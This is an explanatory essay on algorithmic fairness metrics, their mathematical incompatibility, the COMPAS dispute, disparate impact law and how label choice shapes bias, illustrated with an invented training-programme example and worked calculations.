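# Fairness metrics, value judgements and laws that require equal outcomes across groups

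## How automated decisions are made and measured

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or substantially shapes, by scoring or sorting people. Employers use such software to screen job applicants, banks to approve loans, insurers to set premiums and welfare agencies to choose which claims to investigate. Algorithmic fairness is the field that studies whether these systems treat people fairly. Most of its research compares protected groups, which share a trait covered by discrimination law, such as race or sex. Its basic tool is the fairness metric, a statistic that compares how a system treats different groups or how well it performs for them. Specialists in educational testing worked out several of these metrics in the 1960s and 1970s, and computer scientists later rediscovered them. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), by the computer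 scientist Arvind Narayanan, takes stock of algorithmic fairness as a movement of researchers, journalists and civil rights groups, which was then a little over a decade old.

### From records to decisions

A decision system is a rule that turns what the decision-maker knows about a person into a decision. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, write it as a mapping from a list of features to a yes or a no. Their example is a bank that must grant or refuse a loan without knowing whether the applicant will repay.

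For many automated decision systems, developers first collect records of past cases with known outcomes. A lender might use former borrowers' incomes, debts and payment histories, along with whether each borrower repaid. A learning algorithm searches these records for combinations of features associated with repayment. The resulting model then gives each new applicant a score that estimates how often people with similar records repay. A score of 0.6 means an estimated 60 in every 100 such people repay. Because the score describes people with similar records as a group, two applicants with identical records get the same score even if only one of them will repay.

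A model can infer race or sex from records that omit them if it has enough other features, because many ordinary features correlate slightly with group membership.

The other step is choosing the cut-off, the score above which the answer is yes. Suppose the decision-maker gains *b* from a good outcome, loses *c* from a bad one, and neither gains nor loses from a refusal. Accepting a person whose chance of a good outcome is *p* then yields an average gain of *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *c* / (*b* + *c*). In an example from Wilms and Heitz, the decision-maker gains 1 from a success and loses 0.5 from a failure, so the best cut-off is 0.5 / 1.5, or one third. A lender that loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan should refuse anyone whose chance of repaying is below six sevenths, about 86%. The data supply *p* but not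 *b* or *c*, which in this calculation stand for the decision-maker's gains and losses, not the applicant's.

### One cut-off, two groups

In an invented example, a training programme has 1,000 applicants from group A, of whom 500 would succeed, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 200 would. The programme's model sorts them into high scorers and low scorers. In both groups, 60% of high scorers and 10% of low scorers would succeed. Group A has 800 high scorers and group B has 200. The programme admits every high scorer and rejects everyone else.

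| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would succeed | 500 | 200 |
| High scorers (admitted) | 800 | 200 |
| … who succeed | 480 | 120 |
| … who fail | 320 | 80 |
| Low scorers (rejected) | 200 | 800 |
| … who would have succeeded | 20 | 80 |
| … who would have failed | 180 | 720 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome the model predicts. Here that outcome is success on the course, and the base rate is 50% in A and 20% in B. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, which is 80% in A and 20% in B. Demographic parity means equal selection rates across groups, so the programme does not meet it, with a gap of 60 percentage points.

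A false positive is someone the programme admits who then fails. The false positive rate is the share of people in a group who would fail but are admitted, which is 320 out of 500 in A (64%) and 80 out of 800 in B (10%). A false negative is someone the programme rejects who would have succeeded. The false negative rate is the share of potential successes who are rejected, which is 20 out of 500 in A (4%) and 80 out of 200 in B (40%). Error-rate parity means that both rates are equal across groups, and here neither is. The programme is ten times as likely to reject an applicant from B who would succeed as it is to reject such an applicant from A.

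Calibration means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group. The programme's scores are exactly calibrated, since 60% of high scorers and 10% of low scorers succeed in both A and B. A check of only the people admitted would find the same 60% success rate in each group, with 480 successes out of 800 in A and 120 out of 200 in B, and might reveal no problem. Overall accuracy is higher for B. The model classifies 840 of B's applicants correctly and only 660 of A's, mainly because most of B's applicants would fail and the model rejects most of them.

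So the same table supports both a complaint and a defence, and when base rates differ, no decision rule can satisfy every metric at once, except in special cases. Error rates can differ between groups even when the scores are not flawed. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) borrows an example in which professional thieves have a 90% chance of reoffending and amateurs have a 10% chance. One group contains 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and the other contains 10 professionals and 100 amateurs. Suppose a court applies one sensible rule to everyone, flagging professionals as dangerous and letting amateurs go. Its false positive rate is 53% in the group with many professionals and 1% in the other, and the false negative rates are reversed. The review concludes that when base rates differ, these metrics cannot show whether unfairness comes from biased data or from the base rates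 themselves.

The term "positive" can also mislead, because it refers to whatever the model predicts, whether or not that is good for the person concerned. In the example of the thieves, the model predicts a crime, so a false positive harms the person, whereas in the training programme a false positive gives the person a place.

The table includes information that real decision-makers don't have. A programme that rejects 800 people from group B never finds out that 80 of them would have succeeded. It can count its false positives as trainees drop out, but it can only estimate its false negatives, for instance by admitting a few randomly chosen low scorers.

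### Treatment and impact

Lawyers, unlike statisticians, divide discrimination into disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. The training programme would do this if it required a higher score from applicants in group B than from those in group A. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens one group more than another. Some US statutes make such a rule unlawful unless the decision-maker can justify it, and European law has a near equivalent called indirect discrimination.

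The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) illustrates disparate impact with a hypothetical stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall. The rule does not mention sex, but it excludes far more women than men. The employer might argue that workers have to reach the top shelves, and the applicants might reply that they could use a step stool.

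The training programme is in a similar position. It applies one cut-off to everyone, so the rule is neutral on its face, but it admits group B at a quarter of group A's rate. US guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) treat a ratio below four fifths between two groups' selection rates as evidence of disparate impact. Whether the programme has broken the law then depends on whether those who run it can justify its scores.

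Equal results do not prove equal treatment. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes models that favour a group because of one feature and penalise it because of another, so that the two effects cancel out. Such a model selects both groups at the same rate even though it judges their members on different grounds.

### Facts, techniques and judgements

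People who argue about a gap like the one between A and B may disagree about how large it is, how to change it, or whether it is acceptable. Each of these questions calls for a different kind of answer.

The size of the gap is a factual question, but it can be hard to answer when numbers are small, because chance alone produces gaps. If a programme decided on 20 applicants from each of two groups by tossing a coin for each person, the selection rates would differ by ten percentage points or more in nearly two thirds of cases. With 1,000 applicants in each group, this would almost never happen. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, call a fairness metric "evidence, not a verdict" and complain that engineers often fail to distinguish chance gaps from real ones, with some retraining a model in response to noise and others dismissing a gap that is real and lasting.

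How to change the gap is a technical question. Ferrara sorts the methods by when engineers apply them. Pre-processing alters the data before training, for example by giving some people's records more weight. In-processing adds a penalty for unfairness to the training objective. Post-processing leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its scores, cut-offs or final decisions.

The training programme could use post-processing to equalise its selection rates while still filling 1,000 places. It would admit 500 of A's 800 high scorers, chosen by lottery, and all 200 of B's high scorers plus 300 of B's low scorers, also chosen by lottery. About 450 trainees would then succeed instead of 600. This drop can be calculated as reliably as the gap in selection rates. The programme would also have to use each applicant's group to make its decisions, which reintroduces disparate treatment.

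Deciding whether equal selection justifies 150 fewer successes, or whether the original gap was unjust, requires a value judgement. This is a judgement about what is good, owed or acceptable, which facts and mathematics alone do not settle. Narayanan treats the strength of a fairness intervention as a value judgement and adds that it "requires political contestation".

Technical work often contains unstated value judgements. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), which tests fairness methods in eight domains, treats a difference in selection rates below 0.1 as broadly acceptable. According to the paper, this threshold is a research convention and not a binding legal standard. Selection rates of 10% and 5% meet it, even though one group is selected at half the rate of the other, while rates of 90% and 75% do not.

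Fan and Wang try to improve on a fixed threshold with a procedure that combines the size of a gap, its uncertainty and the number of people it is based on. It then recommends that the organisation mitigate the gap, collect more data, monitor or do nothing. In their simulations, the procedure reduced the average loss from decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the size of the gap alone. But it also depends on the burden of intervening, what is at stake in waiting and how much uncertainty the organisation will tolerate, and a sample of applicants doesn't contain this information. Fan and Wang say that a statistically stable recommendation need not be morally or legally correct.

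The separation claim is that specialists can do the technical work without making value judgements and leave those to someone else. If it is true, a legislature or a company board can decide what fairness demands, set the tolerances, and give engineers a specification. If it is false, engineers are already deciding what people are owed, perhaps without noticing.

### What "equal outcomes" can mean

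If a law requires similar outcomes across groups, what a decision-maker must do to comply depends partly on which outcomes the law compares.

The most familiar reading of "equal outcomes" is equal selection, which for the training programme would mean admitting the same share of A as of B. The results of the course would still be unequal, since the lottery above yields about 300 successful trainees from A and 150 from B. Equal error rates would mean that among applicants who would succeed, those from A and B had the same chance of a place, and that the same was true among applicants who would fail.

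When everyone gets the product but on different terms, as in insurance, fairness metrics compare prices. Suppose the programme accepted everyone and charged each applicant the expected cost of failure, at $1,000 per failure. High scorers would pay $400 and low scorers $900. Two people with the same score would always pay the same, but the average fee would be $500 in A and $800 in B. "Equal prices" could mean equal fees for people with the same score, which this programme would charge, or equal average fees in A and B, which it would not.

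Few laws require identical figures for every group. Most forbid gaps that the decision-maker cannot justify, and the Congressional Research Service notes that US courts do not impose liability for a statistical disparity alone. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* defends disparate impact law as a test for hidden barriers, under which a system that harms one group is allowed if it serves an important interest and no less discriminatory design is available.

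Critics answer that decision-makers who fear a lawsuit will equalize outcomes across groups even when a gap is justified, so a ban on unjustified gaps works much like a requirement for equal outcomes. The US Justice Department took a similar position in June 2026 on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination. Its Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the federal employment regulator's reading of the disparate impact provisions is unconstitutional. According to the opinion, as quoted by Mondaq, Title VII "guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes". The opinion does not change the statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it, as an employment lawyer told SHRM, the human resources association.

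Banks et al. (2026), in the *Stanford Law Review Online*, expect that AI will often reproduce racial disparities without anyone intending it. They warn that courts applying a constitutional rule of colour-blindness could strike down laws that require, or merely permit, a response to these disparities.

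## Why the main fairness metrics cannot all be satisfied

Demographic parity, error-rate parity and calibration compare different subsets of the same two groups. For the training programme, let *D* be the decision (1 for a place, 0 for a rejection), *Y* the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) and *S* the score. Then P(*D* = 1 | A) is the share of group A that the programme admits. Adding a condition after the bar restricts the comparison to people who meet it.

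### What each metric compares

Demographic parity compares all applicants:

P(*D* = 1 | A) = P(*D* = 1 | B)

Demographic parity reflects the view that a benefit should reach every group in the same proportion. The philosopher Brian Hedden reports in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that many researchers reject it because even a perfect predictor would violate it whenever base rates differ. With perfect predictions, a programme would admit 500 people from group A and 200 from group B. This objection will not persuade someone who thinks the gap in base rates is itself unjust.

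Error-rate parity compares people with the same outcome, first those who would fail and then those who would succeed:

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, A) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, B)

P(*D* = 0 | *Y* = 1, A) = P(*D* = 0 | *Y* = 1, B)

The moral idea behind this pair of conditions is that people who would behave the same way should have the same chance of each decision, whatever their group. Computer scientists often call the pair "equalized odds".

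Calibration compares people with the same score, and the equation must hold for every score *s*:

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, B)

The idea is that a score should be equally good evidence about anyone who receives it. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) adds a practical reason. If high scorers succeeded 70% of the time in one group and 50% in the other, anyone using the scores would have an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

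Predictive parity applies the same idea to decisions. It holds when people who receive a favourable decision succeed at the same rate in each group. Statisticians call this rate the positive predictive value (PPV). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that calibrated scores can fail this test, because the people above a cut-off may be far above it in one group and only just above in another. The training programme has only two scores, so this problem does not arise, and PPV is 60% in both groups.

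All these metrics compare averages, so they reveal little about how particular people are treated. A programme that drew names from a hat would meet both demographic parity and error-rate parity. Individual fairness, which Wilms and Heitz list among the alternatives to group metrics, requires that similar people receive similar decisions. But someone has to choose the measure of similarity, and decide, for example, whether two applicants with the same exam marks are still similar if one of them worked nights while studying.

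### The COMPAS dispute of 2016

The conflict between these metrics became widely known through COMPAS, a tool that courts in several American states use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, computes the scores from 137 questions, none of which is about race. In May 2016, after an investigation, the news organisation ProPublica called the tool biased against black defendants.

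ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained two years of scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to court records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, so the data record arrests, not crimes. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated 1 to 4 as low risk and 5 to 10 as higher risk. A false positive here is a defendant with a higher-risk score and no new arrest.

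| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher scorers with a new arrest (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its complaint on the two error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have a low score.

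Northpointe replied in July 2016 that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. The last row of ProPublica's own figures shows that a higher-risk score was about equally accurate for both races, and other researchers also found that COMPAS was well calibrated. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the law professor Deborah Hellman (2020) describes Northpointe as starting from the score and asking what people with that score went on to do, and ProPublica as starting from what people did and asking how the tool had scored them.

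Both sides calculated correctly but used different denominators. Of the 1,795 black defendants who had no new arrest, 805 had a higher score, which gives ProPublica's figure of 45%. The same 805 are 37% of the 2,174 black defendants who had a higher score. The corresponding figure for white defendants is 41%.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the reporters misapplied the cut-off for screening dates, which inflated the overall rate of reoffending in their data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the predictive values but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

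### Why different base rates force a choice

Chouldechova showed that the two findings about COMPAS come from a single equation. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. Of these, *pN* would succeed, and the programme admits a share 1 − FNR of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. That gives *pN*(1 − FNR) true positives. Since PPV is the share of admitted people who succeed, each true positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives on average. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who would fail then gives the false positive rate:

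FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In group A of the training programme, *p* is 0.5, PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.04, so the false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.96, or 64%. In group B, *p* is 0.2, PPV is also 0.6 and FNR is 0.4, so the rate is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 10%. Both rates match the earlier counts.

If two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate, only the first factor, *p*/(1 − *p*), can still differ, and it does whenever the base rates differ. The false positive rates then differ too, unless the programme never admits anyone who would fail. In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. If the white defendants had had the same PPV and false negative rate as the black defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 27%, still far below the black defendants' 45%. So most of the gap that ProPublica found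 would remain.

Some critics of ProPublica's analysis thought that its cut-off of 4 was too low and that 7 would be more suitable. Chouldechova found that a significant imbalance in the error rates remains at 7.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar theorem for scores, before anyone sets a cut-off. It concerns three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated in each group, in the strict sense that people with a score of 0.6 have the outcome 60% of the time.
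- People who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

The theorem states that all three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the two base rates are equal. A short proof is possible. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate *p*. Let *y* be the average score of those who would succeed and *x* the average score of those who would fail. Then *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which rearranges to:

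(1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Prediction is then perfect, because everyone who would fail scores 0 and everyone who would succeed scores 1. The training programme's predictions are far from perfect. Its successful applicants score 0.58 on average in A and 0.40 in B, and its unsuccessful ones score 0.42 in A and 0.15 in B.

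If base rates are equal across groups, a system can meet all three conditions, but it does not do so automatically. One way is to give everyone the base rate as a score, though Kleinberg and colleagues concede that such scores are not very informative. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, whether by software or by a judge's hunches.

### What each kind of equality costs

The table shows how the choice affects the training programme by comparing four ways of filling its 1,000 places. Where there are two figures, the first is for group A and the second for group B.

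| | One cut-off | Equal selection | Equal error rates | Lottery for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 800, 200 | 500, 500 | 532, 468 | 500, 500 |
| False positive rate | 64%, 10% | 40%, 44% | 43%, 43% | 50%, 50% |
| False negative rate | 4%, 40% | 40%, 25% | 36%, 36% | 50%, 50% |
| Success among those admitted | 60%, 60% | 60%, 30% | 60%, 27% | 50%, 20% |
| Total successes | 600 | 450 | 447 | 350 |

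Equal selection results in the 150 fewer successes mentioned earlier, because it moves 300 places from high scorers in group A, who have a 60% chance of success, to low scorers in group B, who have a 10% chance. The groups' false positive rates become almost equal, but the gap in false negative rates reverses, so capable applicants in group A are now more likely to be rejected than those in group B.

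Equal error rates involve a slightly greater loss and require an odd way of selecting applicants. The best available mix takes 532 of A's high scorers by lottery. From B, it admits 306 low scorers while turning away 38 of the 200 high scorers, solely to make errors as common in B as in A. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025) calls randomising a model's predictions in this way "intuitively disturbing".

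A programme that required both equal selection rates and equal error rates would have to ignore its scores. A group's selection rate is *p* × (1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*) × FPR, where *p* is the share of the group who would succeed. If the two groups have the same error rates but different values of *p*, their selection rates can match only when 1 − FNR equals FPR. People who would succeed are then no more likely to get a place than people who would fail, so the only option left is the lottery, which produces 350 successes.

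### From impossibility to a value choice

Many writers infer from these results that choosing a fairness metric requires a value judgement. Their first premise is that no system can satisfy every metric, except in special cases, so someone has to choose. Their second is that there is no argument for the right metric that people with different views of justice could all accept. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but it does not show that engineers should be the ones to make the judgement.

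Wilms and Heitz describe the choice of a fairness criterion as both a philosophical and a mathematical problem. Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, agrees that technical methods cannot determine which measure to prefer. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend a metric, and conclude only that nearly any set of risk scores is open to "natural criticisms on the grounds of bias".

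Hedden rejects the second premise, at least for predictions. In Hedden's thought experiment, each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The best way to predict whose coin will land heads is to use the number on the label as the score and predict heads whenever it is above 0.5. This method ignores which room a person is in and nobody could improve on it, so it seems perfectly fair.

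Room A contains 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Ten heads are expected in each room, so the base rates are equal. The method predicts heads for the people with the higher-labelled coins, who make up 60% of room A and 50% of room B. These predictions of heads are correct 75% of the time in A and 60% in B. The false positive rate is 30% in A and 40% in B, and the false negative rate is 10% in A and 40% in B. Errors are more common in room B only because its coins are harder to predict. Hedden checks eleven proposed criteria against this case, and the method satisfies only calibration. If a perfectly fair method can violate the other ten, none of them is necessary for fairness.

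The argument is valid, but it covers only predictions. Hedden allows that someone can use a fair prediction to make an unfair decision, and mentions different cut-offs for different groups as one possible remedy, alongside changes outside the system such as tax reform. The training programme's scores are already calibrated, but the programme still has to decide whom to admit, and every column of the table above is compatible with those scores.

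Calibration is also a weak requirement. If the programme gave everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in B a score of 0.2, its scores would be perfectly calibrated, and any cut-off between the two would admit all of A and none of B. Hedden accepts that calibration is probably not sufficient and suggests that fairness may also require a predictor to ignore group membership. But these two requirements can conflict. Suppose the coins have no labels, and we know only that coins in room A land heads 10% of the time and coins in room B 30% of the time. Then only a score that depends on the room is calibrated. Hedden is inclined to allow the use of group membership in such a case. Someone more worried about disparate treatment would give up calibration instead, and there is no neutral way to choose between them based on the thought experiment alone.

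Other philosophers doubt that calibration is necessary. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary hiring we do not treat a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply to Hedden which holds that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. Hedden grants that the rooms are unlike races or sexes, which have a history of oppression and influence the features that people have. This difference leaves room for the other ten criteria as requirements in particular settings, but not as universal requirements, since one counterexample defeats a universal claim.

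### Are unequal error rates unfair?

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues more specifically against requiring equal false positive rates. Long compares groups to two sections of a graded class. The sections may have different false positive rates, but a student has no reason to prefer one if the same work would earn the same grade in both. Similarly, a low scorer from group B would also score low in group A, and the training programme would reject that person either way.

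A false positive rate also depends on applicants who have little chance of being accepted. Suppose another 1,000 low scorers apply from group A, of whom 900 would fail. The programme rejects them all and treats everyone else as before. Its false positive rate in A drops from 64% to 23%, because the 320 false positives are now divided by 1,400 applicants who would fail instead of 500. It is hard to see how this makes the programme fairer to the original applicants.

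Long adds that equalising false positive rates generally requires different cut-offs for different groups, so some people with the same estimated risk receive different decisions. If that is unfair, meeting this metric requires treating people unfairly. This argument rules out one metric but doesn't show where a common cut-off should be. Long accepts that setting one involves values, because the right cut-off depends on how bad each kind of error is.

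Hellman argues that error rates are relevant to fairness because calibration and predictive parity concern what to believe, whereas fairness usually concerns what to do. In one example, a bat has appeared in a baby's house. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies but recommends treatment anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. Even a perfectly accurate estimate of the risk would not determine the decision. Similarly, the fact that a score is equally reliable for two groups does not show that acting on it treats them fairly.

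Chouldechova gives a formula for how unequal false positive rates can lead to unequal sentences. Suppose a court adds 12 months to the sentence of everyone with a higher-risk score. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the races is 12 months multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, black defendants in this group would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants, even though the predictions are equally accurate for both races.

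Hellman's preferred measure is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. For COMPAS, it is 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so errors tended to be too harsh on black defendants and too lenient on white defendants. Hellman treats unequal ratios as [reason to suspect] that the data contain bias or that the algorithm is compounding an earlier injustice, not as unfair in themselves. This view is compatible with Hedden's coin example, where the ratios are 3 and 1 but nothing is unfair, because Hedden also accepts that a violated criterion can be evidence of unfairness.

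As a remedy, Hellman proposes more accurate prediction, which reduces both false positives and false negatives. Designers might improve accuracy by letting a model use different facts to predict reoffending for defendants of different races. Housing instability, for instance, might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among black defendants.

Neither Long nor Hellman supplies a metric for decisions that everyone has reason to accept, so people who want one usually turn to a theory of justice. Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, matches metrics to such theories, and they disagree about the training programme's single cut-off:

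- A view that focuses on compensating people for harm compares false negative rates when a system hands out benefits. The programme fails, with 4% in A and 40% in B.
- A libertarian view tolerates gaps in error rates that are no larger than the gap in base rates. That gap is 30 percentage points, and the programme fails again, with gaps of 54 and 36 points.
- A view based on desert requires equal selection among people who are alike in what they have earned through effort. If the scores reflect only effort, the programme passes, because it admits every high scorer from both groups.

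Buijsman draws on John Rawls's theory, which holds that inequalities must benefit the worst off. He argues that a designer should identify the most vulnerable group and prioritise the metric that affects it most. In lending, this can count against demographic parity, because equal approval rates may give a poorer group more loans that its members cannot afford, and the resulting defaults leave them worse off. This is a reasoned way to choose between metrics, but it depends on accepting Rawls's theory.

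### How large a gap is acceptable?

The first premise looks weaker if a small gap between groups is acceptable. Suppose the positive predictive value is 80% and the false negative rate is 20% in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 45%, Chouldechova's equation gives false positive rates of 20% and 16%, a difference many people would accept. But with base rates of 50% and 20%, they are 20% and 5%.

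Accurate prediction also reduces the conflict. If PPV is 95% and the false negative rate is 5% in both groups, base rates of 50% and 20% produce false positive rates of 5% and 1.25%, less than four points apart. Kleinberg and colleagues proved more generally that a system can come close to meeting their three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The smaller the permitted gaps, the closer one or the other must be. Allowing small gaps therefore makes the conflict manageable in some settings but not in others, including the training programme.

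Another way to avoid the conflict is to relax a metric's definition. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a weaker condition than calibration, called Spanning, which every calibrated score meets. Unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with error-rate parity outside trivial cases. Whether it preserves enough of what makes calibration valuable is a value judgement.

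Someone also has to decide how large a gap to tolerate, and statistics can help with part of that decision. Ferrara replaces fixed thresholds with tests that adapt to a group's size and identify the smallest gap that the data could reveal. An auditor then knows which gaps are too small to detect, but whether a gap is detectable does not settle whether it is serious.

The choice between measuring a gap as a difference or as a ratio also matters. False positive rates of 5% and 1.25% differ by 3.75 percentage points, but the first is four times the second. If a false positive meant a wrongful fraud investigation, innocent people in the first group would be four times as likely to face one, and they might not accept a tolerance stated in percentage points.

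In the training programme, each percentage point cut from the gap in selection rates means 2.5 fewer successes. Narrowing the gap from 60 points to 20 would mean 100 fewer successes, and narrowing it to 10 would mean 125 fewer. Engineers can calculate the loss for any permitted gap, but as Buijsman says of such trade-offs, there is no technical answer to which one to choose.

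## Value choices made before any metric is applied

Every figure in the training programme's table depends on four earlier choices. Someone decided what counts as success on the course, trusted the records of who had succeeded, divided the applicants into groups A and B, and reported the gap between them in percentage points. Fairness metrics take all four choices as given. A different choice can make the programme fail a fairness test it would otherwise pass, even if it admits the same people.

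### What to predict

A model's label is the outcome it learns to predict. The best-known study of label choice is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). It examined software that American health systems use to choose patients for care management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and doctors. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs. The software's label was each patient's medical costs in the coming year, on the reasoning that sicker people usually cost more to treat.

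The researchers obtained scores, insurance claims and medical records for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. The scores were well calibrated as predictions of cost. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 on average, and white patients $4,995. However, the scores were not well calibrated as predictions of health. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

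The software did not use race. The gap arose because black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including practical barriers to getting care and lower trust in doctors.

The study gives two estimates of what a correction would do, and readers often confuse them. In the first, a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which a real model has to predict. For the second, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on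 different labels and compared the 3% of patients each scored highest.

| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced by 84% the excess of chronic conditions among black patients compared with white patients who had the same score. According to *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* in Becker's Hospital Review, two New York state departments told UnitedHealth Group in a letter on 25 October 2019 to prove that the software was unbiased or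 stop using it. Business Insider reported that Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate discrimination by algorithms more generally.

Whether the cost label was a mistake depends on what the programme was for. If the aim was to help the sickest patients, cost was a poor measure, as the medical records show. But such programmes also exist to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice for that purpose. The table shows that the patients selected by the model trained on chronic conditions account for more illness and less spending. No further data could show whether a health system should give priority to illness or spending. Even the health label contains a judgement, since a simple count of conditions gives high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure.

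Lung cancer screening raises a similar problem. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) compares models that predict who will develop the disease with one that predicts how many years of life a scan would add. Black Americans have a lower average life expectancy, which researchers attribute to circumstances such as income and geography. The second kind of model could therefore rank a Black patient below a white patient with the same risk of cancer. Even if both kinds of model were perfectly accurate, people could still disagree about whether a shorter life expectancy caused by poverty should lower a patient's priority for screening.

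### Measuring things that nobody can observe

Health need is what social scientists call a construct, a quality that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from something else. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that many harms blamed on algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and the measure used for it. They borrow two kinds of test from the social sciences.

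A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when what it is meant to measure has not changed. One model of teacher effectiveness gave an experienced New York teacher 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the scores were probably measuring something else.

A measure is valid if it captures the right thing. COMPAS counts false arrests as reoffending and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. Comparing it with other risk tools may not expose this flaw, because tools that also rely on arrests would tend to give similar results. Jacobs and Wallach include a measure's social consequences in their tests of validity, so for them even a technical check involves asking what kind of world the measure's users want.

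Some constructs are also contested, meaning that people disagree about what they are. Jacobs and Wallach count fairness among them. They distinguish disputes about how to measure an agreed idea from disputes between rival ideas, which are about values. In their view, the COMPAS dispute was about values, and conducting it in mathematical terms hid the value choice from the people it affected most.

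A rough test for any of these choices is whether the two sides would still disagree if they could measure everything perfectly. In the health case, someone who wants to save money would still disagree with someone who wants to treat the sickest patients.

### Which records count as the truth

Even when everyone agrees on what to predict, the records may be less accurate for one group than for another. Suppose the training programme counts a trainee as successful only if a supervisor signs off their work. Supervisors make no mistakes in group A, but in group B they fail to sign off a third of the trainees who really succeed, and they do this equally often for high and low scorers. Group B therefore has 200 successes on record, although 300 of its trainees really succeeded.

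| Group B | On the records | In truth |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed | 200 | 300 |
| Success among high scorers | 60% | 90% |
| Success among low scorers | 10% | 15% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 3% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |

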